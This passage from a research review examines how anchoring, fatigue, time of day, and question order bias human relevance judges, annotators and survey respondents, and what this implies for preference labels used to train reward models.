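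Shokouhi and colleagues mention in a footnote that in priming studies an experimenter often supplies the earlier information, whereas in anchoring the participants generate it themselves. This distinction does not help to explain the opposite results, because in both experiments the researchers chose the documents and the participants came up with the grades.

The word "priming" also suggests that just having an idea in mind changes the next judgment, and the evidence for that is weaker than it once seemed. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer* (McCarthy and colleagues, 2018) combined several repetitions of a classic experiment in which people worked with mostly hostile or mostly neutral sentences and then judged a person in a story. Those who worked with mostly hostile sentences rated the person 0.08 scale points more hostile, but the person's behavior 0.08 points less hostile.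 The researchers concluded that current methods do not produce a practically meaningful effect that others can routinely detect. Their participants went from sentences to an unrelated story, while assessors compare one document with another of the same kind, so the result does not undermine Scholer and colleagues' finding, but it does make a shifting standard a more plausible explanation than an idea lingering in the assessor's mind.

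Raters have nothing to compare the first item with, so those who start with the worst one can't tell how bad it is relative to the rest. In *Magnitudes of Relevance*, Scholer, Maddalena and colleagues (2014) asked crowd workers to rate the relevance of four documents using any positive numbers they liked. Some workers saw the documents from worst to best, and others saw them in reverse. When the irrelevant document came first, only 50 percent of workers scored it below the marginally relevant one that followed, compared with 72 percent in the reverse order. When the team capped the scale at 100, the figures were 54 and 50 percent, so the advantage disappeared. Each percentage comes from only about 20 to 25 workers, so chance could explain the whole pattern. Preference labelers can compare two responses from the start, so this problem should affect their choices less than their first absolute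 ratings.

An earlier item could also change what a rater pays attention to. For example, a rater who finds an invented citation in one pair might check the citations in the next. This effect would not cancel out when the rater compares two responses. Newell and Ruths (2016) studied how one small crowdsourced image-labeling task affects the next, and Thomas and colleagues describe the result as "negative priming". The term suggests that earlier images made some later answers less likely. Labeling an image is very different from choosing between two responses, so the size of any such effect cannot be applied to preference labeling.

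### When the first response is the anchor

Shokouhi and colleagues' set-up closely resembles a preference pair, since an assessor read two answers to the same query one after the other. In a preference pair, the response the labeler reads first could act as the anchor and the other as the target.

Suppose response A is worth 1.0 and response B 0.2, and raters choose A 69 percent of the time at this gap of 0.8. If assimilation moves the perceived value of the second response a quarter of the way towards that of the first, B rises to 0.4 when raters read A first, and A falls to 0.8 when they read B first. The gap is 0.6 in either order, so raters choose A 65 percent of the time. Contrast of the same strength would widen the gap to 1.0 in both orders and raise the figure to 73 percent. Assimilation within a pair would therefore make raters appear worse at telling the responses apart, and contrast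 would make them appear unusually good at it, but neither would produce a position bias.

The mixed pattern in the Bing experiment could make labelers favor the second response. If a bad first response makes the second look better, a labeler with two equally bad responses will lean towards the second. A lift of 0.2 would make her choose it 55 percent of the time. This is another possible reason, besides those Wang and colleagues suggested, for the slight lean towards the second response in their data.

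These experiments only partly resemble preference labeling. Assessors at Bing had to label the anchor before they judged the target, whereas a preference labeler can usually look back at the first response before deciding anything. Direct comparison may weaken the anchor or strengthen the contrast, but nobody in these experiments worked that way.

### Forms that induce an error on purpose

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, designed forms to provoke particular mistakes. To induce anchoring, he first showed workers a topic and a document's age, length and "k-Index", a meaningless random number. Workers judged whether the document was relevant, then saw its title and text and could revise their answer.

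The guesses were right 49 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After reading the text, workers were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for workers who saw everything at once. A drop of this size would result if workers never revised about 44 percent of their guesses and answered the rest with the usual 81 percent accuracy. When Eickhoff reversed the stages, so that workers judged the text before seeing the three facts, they were as accurate as those who saw everything at once.

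The reversed version is a better guide to Wang and colleagues' form, because their raters read the responses before giving any scores. A form that asked for a first impression before the labeler opened the full responses would be closer to the harmful version.

Eickhoff's test of the *decoy effect* is the only one of these experiments in which people compared items directly. Workers ranked three documents on a topic. Document A was relevant and document B was not. For some workers, the third document resembled B but was even less relevant, and for others it was unrelated to both. Workers ranked B as the most relevant 35 percent of the time when the third document resembled it, compared with 12 percent when it was unrelated. B was the same in both cases, so the third document changed how workers compared B with A.

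A form with two responses has no third option to act as a decoy, so the result matters more for projects in which raters rank several responses at once, especially if one model wrote two similar answers. A response that the labeler remembers from an earlier pair might conceivably act as a decoy, but Eickhoff's workers saw all three documents together, so his experiment did not test this.

Other people's earlier answers can also sway a rater, which is known as the *bandwagon effect*. When Eickhoff showed workers made-up tallies of previous votes, their answers moved towards the supposed majority, whichever answer it favoured. Even true tallies lowered accuracy from 80 to 76 percent, because later workers followed early mistakes. Copying the majority would also make labels look more reliable than they are, because it raises agreement between workers. A preference project can avoid the problem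 by hiding other raters' choices.

Eickhoff then compared all the forms on 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, with three workers for each label. Labels from the plain form matched the experts' labels 79 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent with a decoy, 69 percent with visible votes and 63 percent with the two-stage anchoring form. Thomas and colleagues object that effects produced by manipulating the form "must represent extreme cases". This is a fair objection to the size of the effects, since a sensible project would not ask for a verdict based on a random number. But they still found signs of anchoring in Bing's ordinary labels, which were collected without any manipulation.

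Eickhoff also trained a standard ranking program, LambdaMART, on labels from each form, as a developer trains a reward model on preference labels. He scored the resulting search rankings against expert judgments, with 1 as a perfect score. For comparison, he included BM25, a formula that ranks documents by matching words and needs no training.

| Documents | Trained on labels from the plain form | Trained on labels from the anchoring form | BM25, no training |
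|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Medical articles | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| News | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

In all three collections, the program trained on anchored labels did worse than the formula with no training. More than a third of those labels were wrong, far more than a shift of 0.3 points on a four-point scale would cause. The errors also came from guesses that had almost nothing to do with relevance, so they were closer to random noise than to a preference that raters share. We therefore cannot tell from Eickhoff's rankings how much damage a slight, consistent bias in raters' choices would do to a reward model trained on them.

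## Records of raters at work: search judging and text annotation

Researchers infer what happens over a rater's ordinary working day from the labels, their order and their timestamps. These records are far larger than those from any experiment and come from people doing their usual jobs. But nobody arranged the queue to reveal order effects or assigned raters to be rested or tired, so a change in their labels can have several causes.

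### An hour of judging at Bing

The largest records come from Microsoft. Thomas and colleagues analyzed labels that judges produced as a routine part of developing the Bing search engine. For each query and web page, a judge chose bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect, considering the page's topic, its age and the authority of its source. The team spread the five labels evenly over a scale from 0 to 100, so one step, such as from good to excellent, is 25 points.

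These judges had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and auditors kept checking their scores. Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. The team expects larger effects among people with less training and more pressure to work fast, which would describe many preference labelers with a time limit per task.

A session in this study is a series of labels from one judge with no pause longer than an hour, so a 50-minute lunch doesn't end it. The conclusions were much the same with cut-offs from 30 minutes to several hours. Judges may also have done other work between labels. Across Microsoft's labeling platform, more than half the judges worked on more than one kind of task in any twelve-minute window.

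Simply averaging early and late labels would mislead, because judges who work long sessions may be more generous to begin with. The team therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, which gives each judge her own baseline. In outline:

score = overall average + this judge's offset + b × hours into the session + noise

The offset accounts for how generous a judge is in general, so b mostly reflects how her own scores differ between the start and the end of a session.

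The estimate of b was 1.09 points per hour. When the team counted labels instead of hours, scores rose by 0.013 points per label. The two figures agree if a judge labels about 84 pages an hour, or one every 43 seconds. Scores would rise by 1.09 points if one label in 23 moved up a step. After four hours at that rate, about one label in six would have moved up.

The difference between consecutive scores also shrank, by 0.016 points per label. Judges got faster by 0.16 seconds per label, but they can't have kept speeding up at that rate, because a judge who started at 43 seconds a page would reach zero after about 270 pages.

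### Tired, practiced or used to the buttons

Thomas and colleagues think mental fatigue is the most likely reason that judges worked faster, gave higher scores and varied their scores less. A judge has to check several things besides the topic, such as whether the source has any expertise and whether the page suits the searcher's location. A tired judge may skip these checks and assume that the page is adequate, which would explain all three changes. Practice would explain the speed, but it's less obvious why it would raise scores.

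The records don't rule out causes other than fatigue. The team concedes that its form may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click. A judge may also learn during a session that most pages from a working search engine are decent, and so stop giving extreme scores. A narrower range of scores is a sign of fatigue only if judges also get worse at telling good pages from bad ones.

Microsoft's platform includes gold items, which could have settled this if the team had compared judges' accuracy on them early and late in a session. The team instead used them to study judges who switch between many kinds of task, and found that accuracy was 0.3 percent lower for each additional kind of task in a day.

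Another problem is that the model gives each judge one offset for all her sessions. If she works longer on days when she is in a good mood and scores generously, more of her late hours will fall on those days, and b will be positive even if her standard never changes within a day.

As a session went on, scores rose most steeply around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. and fell from about 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. The team gives the sizes of these changes only as multiples, such as 23 times higher at 8 a.m. and −16 times at 10 p.m., without stating the baseline. The baseline can't be the average of 1.09 points an hour, because scores at 8 a.m. would then climb a full step of the scale every hour.

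If tiredness simply made judges lenient, long hours should raise scores at least as much at midnight as at noon. Time of day may explain part of the reversal, because a judge who starts at 8 a.m. works into hours when scores are generally high, while one who starts at 10 p.m. works into hours when they are lowest. However, that doesn't explain the steep rise at 5 p.m.

### The clock, the calendar and the person

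Scores varied more with the time of day than with the number of hours worked. Average scores were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. and highest in the morning and early afternoon, ranging from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it. That 6.5-point range equals the drift over six hours of a session. The model again included a separate offset for each judge, so the variation isn't just due to different people working at night.

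Thomas and colleagues suggest mood as one explanation, since other researchers have found a similar daily pattern in smiling and in the tone of Twitter posts. Fatigue is another possible explanation, and it would include tiredness from the hours awake before the first label, which a session clock doesn't measure.

The day of the week shifted scores by about another point in either direction, and the pattern varied by country. For example, judges in the United States gave sharply higher scores at weekends, and judges in Spain gave very low scores on Mondays.

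Most changes to a search engine move its score by a few points at most. If judges rate the old version at 4 a.m. and the new one at lunchtime, the new one may appear better only because of the time of day.

Sometimes many judges seem to shift at once. In April 2021, a Bing metric that normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day changed by nearly 1.5 almost overnight. The change came mainly from judges in a few countries, and it disappeared when the team collected new labels. A major religious festival had just begun, and many people observed it in most of the countries with the biggest changes. Hunger or lost sleep could be the cause, but the team says it cannot prove this. Extra labels from the same countries in the same week would have repeated the error whatever its cause, as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example of raters under shared strain.

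All these shifts are small compared with the differences between people. In the model of session length, judges' baselines ranged from 7 to 79 points, and the first and third quartiles were 13 points apart, as much as twelve hours of drift. If a project gives the first half of a queue to one rater and the second half to another, any difference between the halves will therefore mostly reflect the difference between the raters.

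A rater's general severity, leniency and mood cancel out in a preference label because the same rater judges both responses, but the effects of familiarity might not. Bing judges scored each additional page from the same website half a point higher, so the fifth page got about 2 points more than the first. This increase was largely independent of time in the session. A labeler who has read fifty answers in one model's style might likewise come to favor that style, which would help only one response in a pair with an unfamiliar model. The Bing data don't test this.

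### The first label in a session

In over 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges, Thomas and colleagues found that later labels in a session were more likely than usual to match the first. After a first label of "perfect", later labels were 47 percent more likely to be "perfect". After a first label of "bad", they were 9 percent more likely to be "bad" and 14 percent less likely to be "perfect". The pattern held for every label except "fair", which was little used.

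As in Shokouhi and colleagues' experiment, these percentages could arise without any anchoring if some judges were generally lenient, but that can't explain why later labels matched the first less often. The second label in a session was more likely to match the first than the third was, the third more likely than the fourth, and so on. Some time after the tenth label, matches were no more common than chance. The platform had shuffled queries and pages, so neighboring pages should not have been unusually similar.

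This is good evidence that labels close together influence one another or share a cause, but weaker evidence that the first label is special. If a judge's standard changes gradually over several minutes, any two neighboring labels will match more often than two distant ones, and label 20 will resemble label 19 as much as label 2 resembles label 1. The team counted matches only with the first label, and a gradually changing standard would produce the same decline in those matches.

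The direction matches the assimilation that Shokouhi and colleagues found after good documents, but differs from the contrast that Scholer, Kelly and colleagues found after twenty documents of one quality. Bing's judges worked on mixed queries and did not see a run like that, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

### Two result pages side by side

Some of Bing's records closely resemble preference labels. Judges saw two pages of search results for the same query side by side and said which they preferred. In one test the pages differed only in their background, which was white on one and a jarring neon green on the other that made the text hard to read. Thomas and colleagues showed this pair to 1,000 untrained judges, half of whom saw the green page on the left. The green page won 32 percent of the votes when it was on the left and 21 percent when it was on the right, a relative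 gain of 51 percent.

The Bradley-Terry formula with a position term can reproduce these numbers if the gap for the green page is about −1.04 and the position term is 0.29 in favor of the left. If the two pages were equally good, novices with this bias would choose the left one 57 percent of the time.

Another explanation fits equally well, since the green page would also get 32 and 21 percent if 11 percent of the novices clicked on the left page without looking and position had no effect on the others. Which explanation is right matters to a project manager because gold items can catch a few people who aren't looking but won't remove a slight position bias in everyone.

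Experienced judges favored the left page much less. The team collected over 50,000 choices on about 5,000 ordinary pairs, showing each pair five times in each arrangement. Result pages gained about 2 percent from being on the left. If this is a relative gain, like the 51 percent, the left page won about 50.5 percent of the choices, and the position term was only 0.02. The evidence for this effect is modest (p = 0.03).

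Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges, but the material differed too, since the novices saw one absurd pair and the experienced judges saw thousands of realistic ones. A 2 percent lean toward one position would matter only when comparing two nearly equal systems. The team did not examine whether the lean grew during a session. It should grow if tired judges become worse at telling the options apart while position influences them as much as before.

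### The same document twice

Thomas and colleagues had no repeated pages, so they could not check whether judges agreed with themselves. TREC's collections of news stories and web pages happen to contain many near-copies, which Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) used as hidden repeats in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*.

The researchers searched eight years of TREC judgments for pairs of almost identically worded documents on the same topic. Depending on the collection and the grading scale, 15 to 24 percent of the pairs had different labels. These figures exclude pairs in which both copies were labeled "not relevant", which are often easy cases, so the rate for all near-copies would be lower. In the two web collections, which used three grades, 72 and 82 percent of the inconsistencies were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant".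 Preference labelers may similarly be least consistent on pairs that differ little in quality.

TREC's files preserve the order in which assessors saw the documents, so the researchers could count how many documents came between the two copies. In the largest collection, copies with different labels were an average of 213 documents apart, compared with 131 for copies with the same label. The difference was significant in three of the five collections and was in the same direction in the other two.

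This result fits forgetting and shifting criteria better than fatigue. Fatigue could also produce it, because the second copy in a widely separated pair tends to come late. But assessors were also more consistent when they had seen a similar document shortly before the second copy. Such a reminder helps someone who has forgotten her first judgment or whose standard has shifted since, but not someone who is tired.

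Similar evidence comes from a TREC collection for which another team let assessors look for relevant documents by running their own searches, which probably brought near-copies close together. Only 8 percent of the near-copy pairs had inconsistent labels, compared with 16 percent under TREC's usual procedure.

### Runs of equal labels

Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, found that systematic errors by some assessors can greatly affect the ranking of search systems, even where averages remain reliable. They also noticed that one relevant label tended to follow another, but this may be because an assessor's queue can have several relevant documents in a row.

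Scholer and colleagues found the same tendency in the largest web collection. Assessors called a document relevant 42 percent of the time when it followed a relevant one, compared with 20 percent overall. To test whether this pattern came from the assessors or from the order of the documents, the researchers examined duplicate documents whose second label differed from the first. The probability of a switch to "relevant" was 3.0 percent in general and 8.0 percent directly after a relevant document. The probability of a switch to "not relevant" rose from 10.6 percent to 13.5 percent after an irrelevant one.

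Since the text had hardly changed, something other than the document must have changed the label. The researchers call this inertia. As with Bing's first labels, the assessor's standard may instead have varied over time. During a lenient period, an assessor is more likely to call both the previous document and the second copy relevant, without either label affecting the other.

They also ranked the competing search systems twice, using relevant documents from the first half of each queue and then from the second half. In six of the eight years, the two rankings agreed far less than rankings from random halves did. In one year, only three systems were in both top tens. TREC sorted the documents by identification number, which in the early years grouped them by newspaper or agency. The two halves therefore contained different material, so the disagreement does not establish that assessors judged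 differently later on.

### When the previous answer shifts the next one

Text annotation offers a cleaner test, because several people usually label the same item. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, predicted each label from the worker's previous label and from the item's true value, for which they used expert labels where they had them:

label = constant + b₁ × previous label + b₂ × true value + noise

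If workers judge every item on its own, b₁ is zero. It is positive if labels move towards the previous label and negative if they move away from it.

In one two-choice task, workers read about two events and said which had happened first, in batches of ten. After the researchers excluded people who had given the same answer throughout, b₁ was −0.51 on the log-odds scale, which means that a worker who would give an answer 50 percent of the time after giving the opposite answer would repeat it only about 37 percent of the time. In a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the worker would repeat it 45 percent of the time.

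Mathur and colleagues offer two explanations: contrast and the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a streak is about to end). The fallacy seems more plausible for event order, since it's hard to see how one pair of events could make the next pair look different. It could affect preference labelers in the same way.

Numerical ratings moved the other way, slightly towards the previous score. At least 15 workers rated each batch of 100 machine translations on a 100-point slider. The researchers sorted workers by how they rated repeated and deliberately damaged translations. The figures below show how much of a one-point rise in the previous score carried over to the next one, for each third of the batch.

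| Workers | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Rejected | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

Among good and moderate workers, the influence of the previous score fell by two thirds or more over the batch, which is a sign of learning. Workers had almost no instructions, so at first they had little to compare with except the last translation, and they gradually developed their own scale. Fatigue should have made them rely on the previous answer more. The decline also suggests that early items matter more than they would if workers' standards merely wandered, which supports the case for anchoring at Bing.

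Rejected workers relied heavily on the previous score from start to finish. They may have been moving the slider as little as possible, which would look like strong assimilation.

In a third task, rating the emotions in news headlines, Mathur and colleagues found no reliable effect after they excluded workers who performed poorly. Workers gave six other ratings before rating the same emotion again, which may have kept one rating from influencing the next. Raters using a form like Wang and colleagues' also score several qualities between one choice and the next.

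### Why a shared order produces shared errors

All the workers on a batch of translations saw them in the same order. Suppose translation 40 is terrible, and assimilation lowers each worker's score for translation 41 by 3 points. The average of 15 workers is then also 3 points too low, and adding more workers would not correct it. If each worker saw the translations in a different order, translation 41 would follow a bad one for some and a good one for others, and the errors would largely cancel.

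Mathur and colleagues compared translations that workers scored after a good translation with those scored after a bad one. With one worker per translation, those that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher. Averaged over 15 workers, the difference was still 0.12.

The true effect of the order is uncertain. This comparison doesn't adjust for the quality of the translations, and some good ones may have followed other good ones by chance. The figures in the table adjust for quality but probably err in the other direction. The researchers had no expert scores, so they used the workers' average as the true value, and that average includes the part of the error that all workers share.

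Errors that raters share because they saw translations in the same order don't necessarily change the ranking of translation systems, since each system's output follows good and bad translations about equally often. The scores of individual translations are still wrong, and Mathur and colleagues warn against using them to train automatic measures of quality. A reward model is also an automatic measure of quality, and if all the raters of a preference dataset label the pairs in the same order, their labels on a pair can agree because they all saw the same pair just before it.

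Raters sometimes notice that earlier items influence their ratings. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had annotators score texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One annotator felt that after several subjective texts in a row she started to look for signs of objectivity, and rated the next text as more objective than she otherwise would have. She described a contrast effect, whereas Mathur's workers showed assimilation on a similar continuous scale.

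Two of the annotators scored 250 texts again after four months. Their new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, at 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other. The annotators had originally disagreed strongly on most of these texts, so consistency on typical texts is probably better.

### Fewer flags as the task goes on

Beck and colleagues (2024) found that annotators labeled tweets as hate speech and as offensive language slightly less often as the task went on. This leniency drift is in the same direction as the rise in Bing's scores during the day.

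The falling rate of flags has at least three possible causes. Annotators may get used to offensive language, a rude tweet may seem mild after several vile ones, or annotators may be saving effort. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) points out that survey respondents give incorrect answers when this makes a survey less of a burden. A tired annotator may likewise find it easier to mark nothing wrong with a tweet than to weigh each word. Only the third cause is fatigue, so the falling rate alone does not establish it.

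Changing the form can also change how often annotators apply a label. *Annotation Sensitivity* cites an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators flagged 41.3 percent of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen. With the questions on separate screens, they flagged 46.6 percent when the hate question came first and 39.3 percent when it came second. Anyone who rearranged the form halfway through a project could mistake the resulting change for drift in the raters.

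### Faster over weeks, for better or worse

The evidence for fatigue is weaker over longer periods. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) examined nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk to test claims that workers tire or cut corners over weeks and months. It found that individual workers' quality was extremely stable, and that a worker's first five tasks were enough to predict it.

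An experiment also varied the quality required for work to be accepted. Workers below the threshold left instead of improving. Long records therefore tend to overrepresent people who were good from the start. Because people rest between sessions, their quality could be stable from week to week and still dip every afternoon.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, report a pattern that at first looks like fatigue. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets over about ten weeks. The median gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

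The timing suggests that the speedup and the fall in agreement had different causes. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, probably because of practice, since agreement held steady. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had leveled off. The students also spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on those they agreed about.

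The team interprets the longer runs as a sign that at least two of the three students were labeling automatically. But run length also depends on how common each label is. In random order, three equally common labels give an average run of 1.5, and two give 2.0. The mix of labels in the finished dataset would give 1.6. If positive tweets were rarer in the later batches, runs would have lengthened without any loss of attention.

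Agreement depended most on how far apart in time the three students labeled a tweet. It was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute, and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar levels of energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. Later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, so the students spread the work over more days.

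The late batches were therefore also the ones with long gaps, and three annotators are too few to separate the effect of lateness from that of the gaps. The students labeled independently, but those who reached the same tweet within a minute may have been sitting together, and a conversation would also explain agreement of 0.98. The study is better evidence that scheduling effects can look like fatigue than that the annotators were fatigued.

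Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, tested for learning directly. They asked 25 people to identify social influence techniques, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch.

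The average time per text fell from 6.6 minutes in the first round to 5.9 in the second. People also sped up on new texts during the two weeks in between, so remembering the repeated texts may not be the only reason. The experts took less time but listed more possible consequences per text, 3.3 in the second round compared with 2.3 in the first, while the number barely changed among the others. Agreement rose slightly among the experts but not among the others, and the overall change was not significant.

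The researchers also gave a language model 30 labeled texts as examples and had it label the main set. Its labels overlapped slightly more with the annotators' when the examples came from the second round (0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1) than from the first (0.521). The same annotators had labeled the main set, so the better match may mean only that their habits had settled.

The experts became both faster and more detailed, which favors learning over fatigue. For the others, the evidence for learning is mostly that they got faster. Yet the annotators' reported workload rose from 50.8 to 60.6 points on a standard questionnaire, and they reported more effort and frustration. People can therefore get better at a task while finding it more of a strain.

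The study also complicates the use of hidden repeats. On average, annotators kept only 65 percent of their technique labels from the first round, but Markiewicz and colleagues found that many of the changes replaced a vague category with a more specific one. A project manager would see these changes as poor self-consistency, though they may mean that the rater had learned something since the first round.

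The annotators made these gains while working short days. At about six minutes a text, the main set took each person around 17 hours over two weeks, or little more than an hour a day. A labeler who works eight hours with few breaks could learn just as much over time and still do worse work by the evening.

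## Repeated-choice surveys and tests of sustained attention

Survey researchers, unlike those who study work records, control the order of their questions, and some of their surveys look much like preference labeling. In a *stated-choice experiment*, a respondent chooses between two or more options described by a few attributes, such as the fare and travel time of two trains, then repeats this with new options, often eight to sixteen times. Researchers use a formula much like Bradley-Terry to estimate from these choices how much each attribute matters. Bliemer and Rose (2021), in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, trace the method to tests of economic theory that began in 1931, and transport researchers now use it widely.

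In *conjoint experiments*, which date from the 1970s, people rate or rank profiles that differ in several attributes at once. Political scientists often simplify the task to a choice between two profiles, such as two candidates for office.

### Thirty pairs of presidential candidates

In early 2015, a team of political scientists tested how many of these choices people can make before their answers get worse. They paid 4,921 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1.25 each and recruited another 1,613 through a survey company. Each person made 30 choices, far more than in a typical study. Every choice was between two hypothetical candidates for US president. A table listed 4 to 20 attributes of each candidate, from position on abortion to favorite sport, and always included education and party.

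The team assigned the attributes at random, so it could measure how much a candidate's education or party changed the probability that respondents chose her. If respondents stopped reading the tables, these effects would shrink towards zero, as they do in the model when a rater's discrimination factor falls. The figures below are for the Mechanical Turk workers.

| | First choice | Second choice | 30th choice |
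|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of education (percentage points) | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Effect of party (percentage points) | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| Variation in choices that the two explain | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the decline came between the first and second choices. From the second choice to the 30th, the effect of education fell by 8 percent and the effect of party fell by 2 percent, and chance could explain both changes. From the first choice to the 30th, they fell by 25 and 11 percent, so the answers look stable only after the first question.

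The result held in the survey company's sample too. Almost nobody on Mechanical Turk quit early, so the late answers didn't come only from people with more stamina. The effects of other attributes, such as age and military service, also held up, which makes it unlikely that people got through the survey by looking at party alone. These are averages, though, so some people could have gotten tired while others got better at the task.

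### Five travel surveys without a steady decline

*Not Bored Yet* tested whether Bradley and Daly's steep fall in discrimination was typical by examining five other travel surveys, with about 7,200 respondents in the United States, Britain, Denmark and Australia. Each person made between 8 and 16 choices, and the researchers randomized the order so that hard questions were not concentrated at one end. They estimated a separate discrimination factor for each position in the sequence, with the first set to 1.

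None of the surveys showed a steady decline. In one sample of drivers in Atlanta, the factor rose to 1.23 by the eighth and last choice. Among commuters in Sydney it reached 1.34 by the sixteenth, although that rise was not statistically significant. The researchers saw more signs of learning than of fatigue.

A high factor at the start of a session does not prove careful reading, because the factor measures how predictable choices are. Among 1,725 Danes who were not commuting, it fell from 1 to 0.35 between the first choice and the second, which could be mistaken for sudden exhaustion. But on the first question, so many of them had picked the option on the left that their choices were very predictable, and travel time had no statistically significant influence on their answers.

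The Danish respondents' preference for the left-hand option faded as they answered more questions, whereas the simple model predicts that position matters more as a rater gets tired. The researchers suggest that respondents may simplify an unfamiliar first question by taking the first option. Preference labelers might do the same on their first few pairs, but the candidate surveys are evidence against a general rule, since the first choice there depended more on the candidates' education and party than most later choices did.

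The researchers also let the weight on each attribute vary from question to question. This improved the fit in most samples, but the weights mostly changed at random. They thought the trends that did appear, such as growing sensitivity to tolls in two of the Atlanta samples, might show people learning what they wanted. They found little sign that respondents gradually dropped the attributes hardest to judge, which is what a labeler who stopped checking facts would be doing.

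Bradley and Daly may have found so much more fatigue because people got bored of seeing the same options repeatedly. Their survey built its questions from the same nine train services until the answers implied a full ranking. Some preference projects could have this problem too. If raters compare every pairing of four responses to a prompt, they judge six pairs and see each response three times.

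Other studies have reached different conclusions about fatigue. *Not Bored Yet* cites several in which people improved over roughly the first six to ten choices and then declined. In another study, by Savage and Waldman, the quality of answers fell among people who responded online but not among those who responded by mail. Preference labelers work online, whereas three of the five surveys in *Not Bored Yet* used interviewers, whose presence may help people concentrate.

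### Order effects that are not fatigue

Even fully alert respondents can answer differently because of earlier questions. In *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012) surveyed a large sample about improvements to tap water. They systematically varied the order of the questions to test whether answers depended on a question's place in the sequence or on what earlier questions had offered, and found robust evidence that order mattered. In *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments*, Day and Pinto Prades (2010) had already shown that the particular order of questions can matter as well as their position, and that this order affects how people respond to price.

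A household might agree to pay an extra $20 a year for cleaner water if the previous question's price was $40, but refuse if it was $10. This is a contrast effect, like the one Scholer, Kelly and colleagues found in document grades.

The refusal could also be a bargaining tactic. Bateman, Carson and colleagues (2008), in *Choice set awareness and ordering effects in discrete choice experiments*, list strategic behavior as one possible cause of order effects, along with learning and rules of thumb for answering. Someone who has seen the $10 offer may reject $20, hoping to get the lower price. Belton and Sugden (2018), in *Attention and Novelty*, mention another possibility, that people stop believing in any one price after a survey has quoted several. Preference labelers aren't negotiating over anything, so only learning and rules of thumb seem likely to carry over.

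Day and colleagues also told some respondents in advance what all the choices would be. This significantly changed the order effects but did not eliminate them. At least some of the effects therefore probably arise while people work through the questions, because the preview should have removed any that came only from surprise at a new offer.

Fatigue can add to these effects by making people answer more randomly or favor the status quo, as Belton and Sugden note. On a preference form, which has no status quo, a tired labeler might choose "slightly better" or a tie when she would otherwise state a stronger preference.

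### Why a table is easier than two long answers

The survey results are reassuring about short runs of simple choices, but preference labeling can require much more reading. Thirty tables that each compare two candidates on five attributes contain 300 short entries in total, whereas a single pair of 400-word responses contains 800 words. The tables also have the same rows every time, so respondents soon know where to look.

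A survey respondent also doesn't have to check any facts, because if the table lists a candidate as a college graduate, that is true for the purposes of the survey. A labeler who reads that a drug is safe during pregnancy has to find out whether it is, and she can save a lot of effort by assuming so. The candidate surveys gave people little work of this kind to skip, and the political scientists warned that fatigue might set in sooner when the comparisons are complex or unfamiliar.

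The surveys were also short. Thirty choices take 20 minutes at 40 seconds a pair, the rate in the pilot study of code preferences, so we can't use the surveys to learn how people label in their fourth hour.

### Long watches and missed signals

Psychologists have studied longer stretches of attention since 1948, when Mackworth published the first major laboratory experiments on people watching for brief signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. The term refers to a fall in the share of signals that people detect as a watch goes on. In classic results from three laboratories, with watches of up to two hours, people detected 67 to 85 percent of signals at the start and between just over 50 and 75 percent at the end.

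A watcher may miss more signals because she has become worse at telling them from everything else, or because she sees them as well as before but wants stronger evidence before saying "yes". Psychologists separate the two by counting both *hits* ("yes" to a real signal) and *false alarms* ("yes" when there is none). *Beyond detection rate* explains that a loss of discrimination lowers the hit rate and raises the false-alarm rate, whereas a higher threshold for saying "yes" lowers both.

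Suppose a rater checks 1,000 responses for serious errors, and 200 of them contain one. In the morning she flags 160 of those 200, along with 80 of the 800 responses without serious errors. By evening she flags only 120 of the 200. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Errors flagged (of 200) | Sound responses flagged (of 800) | Total flags | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
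| Morning | 160 | 80 | 240 | 2.1 |
| Evening, worse discrimination | 120 | 195 | 315 | 0.9 |
| Evening, higher threshold | 120 | 25 | 145 | 2.1 |

The last column comes from a standard formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

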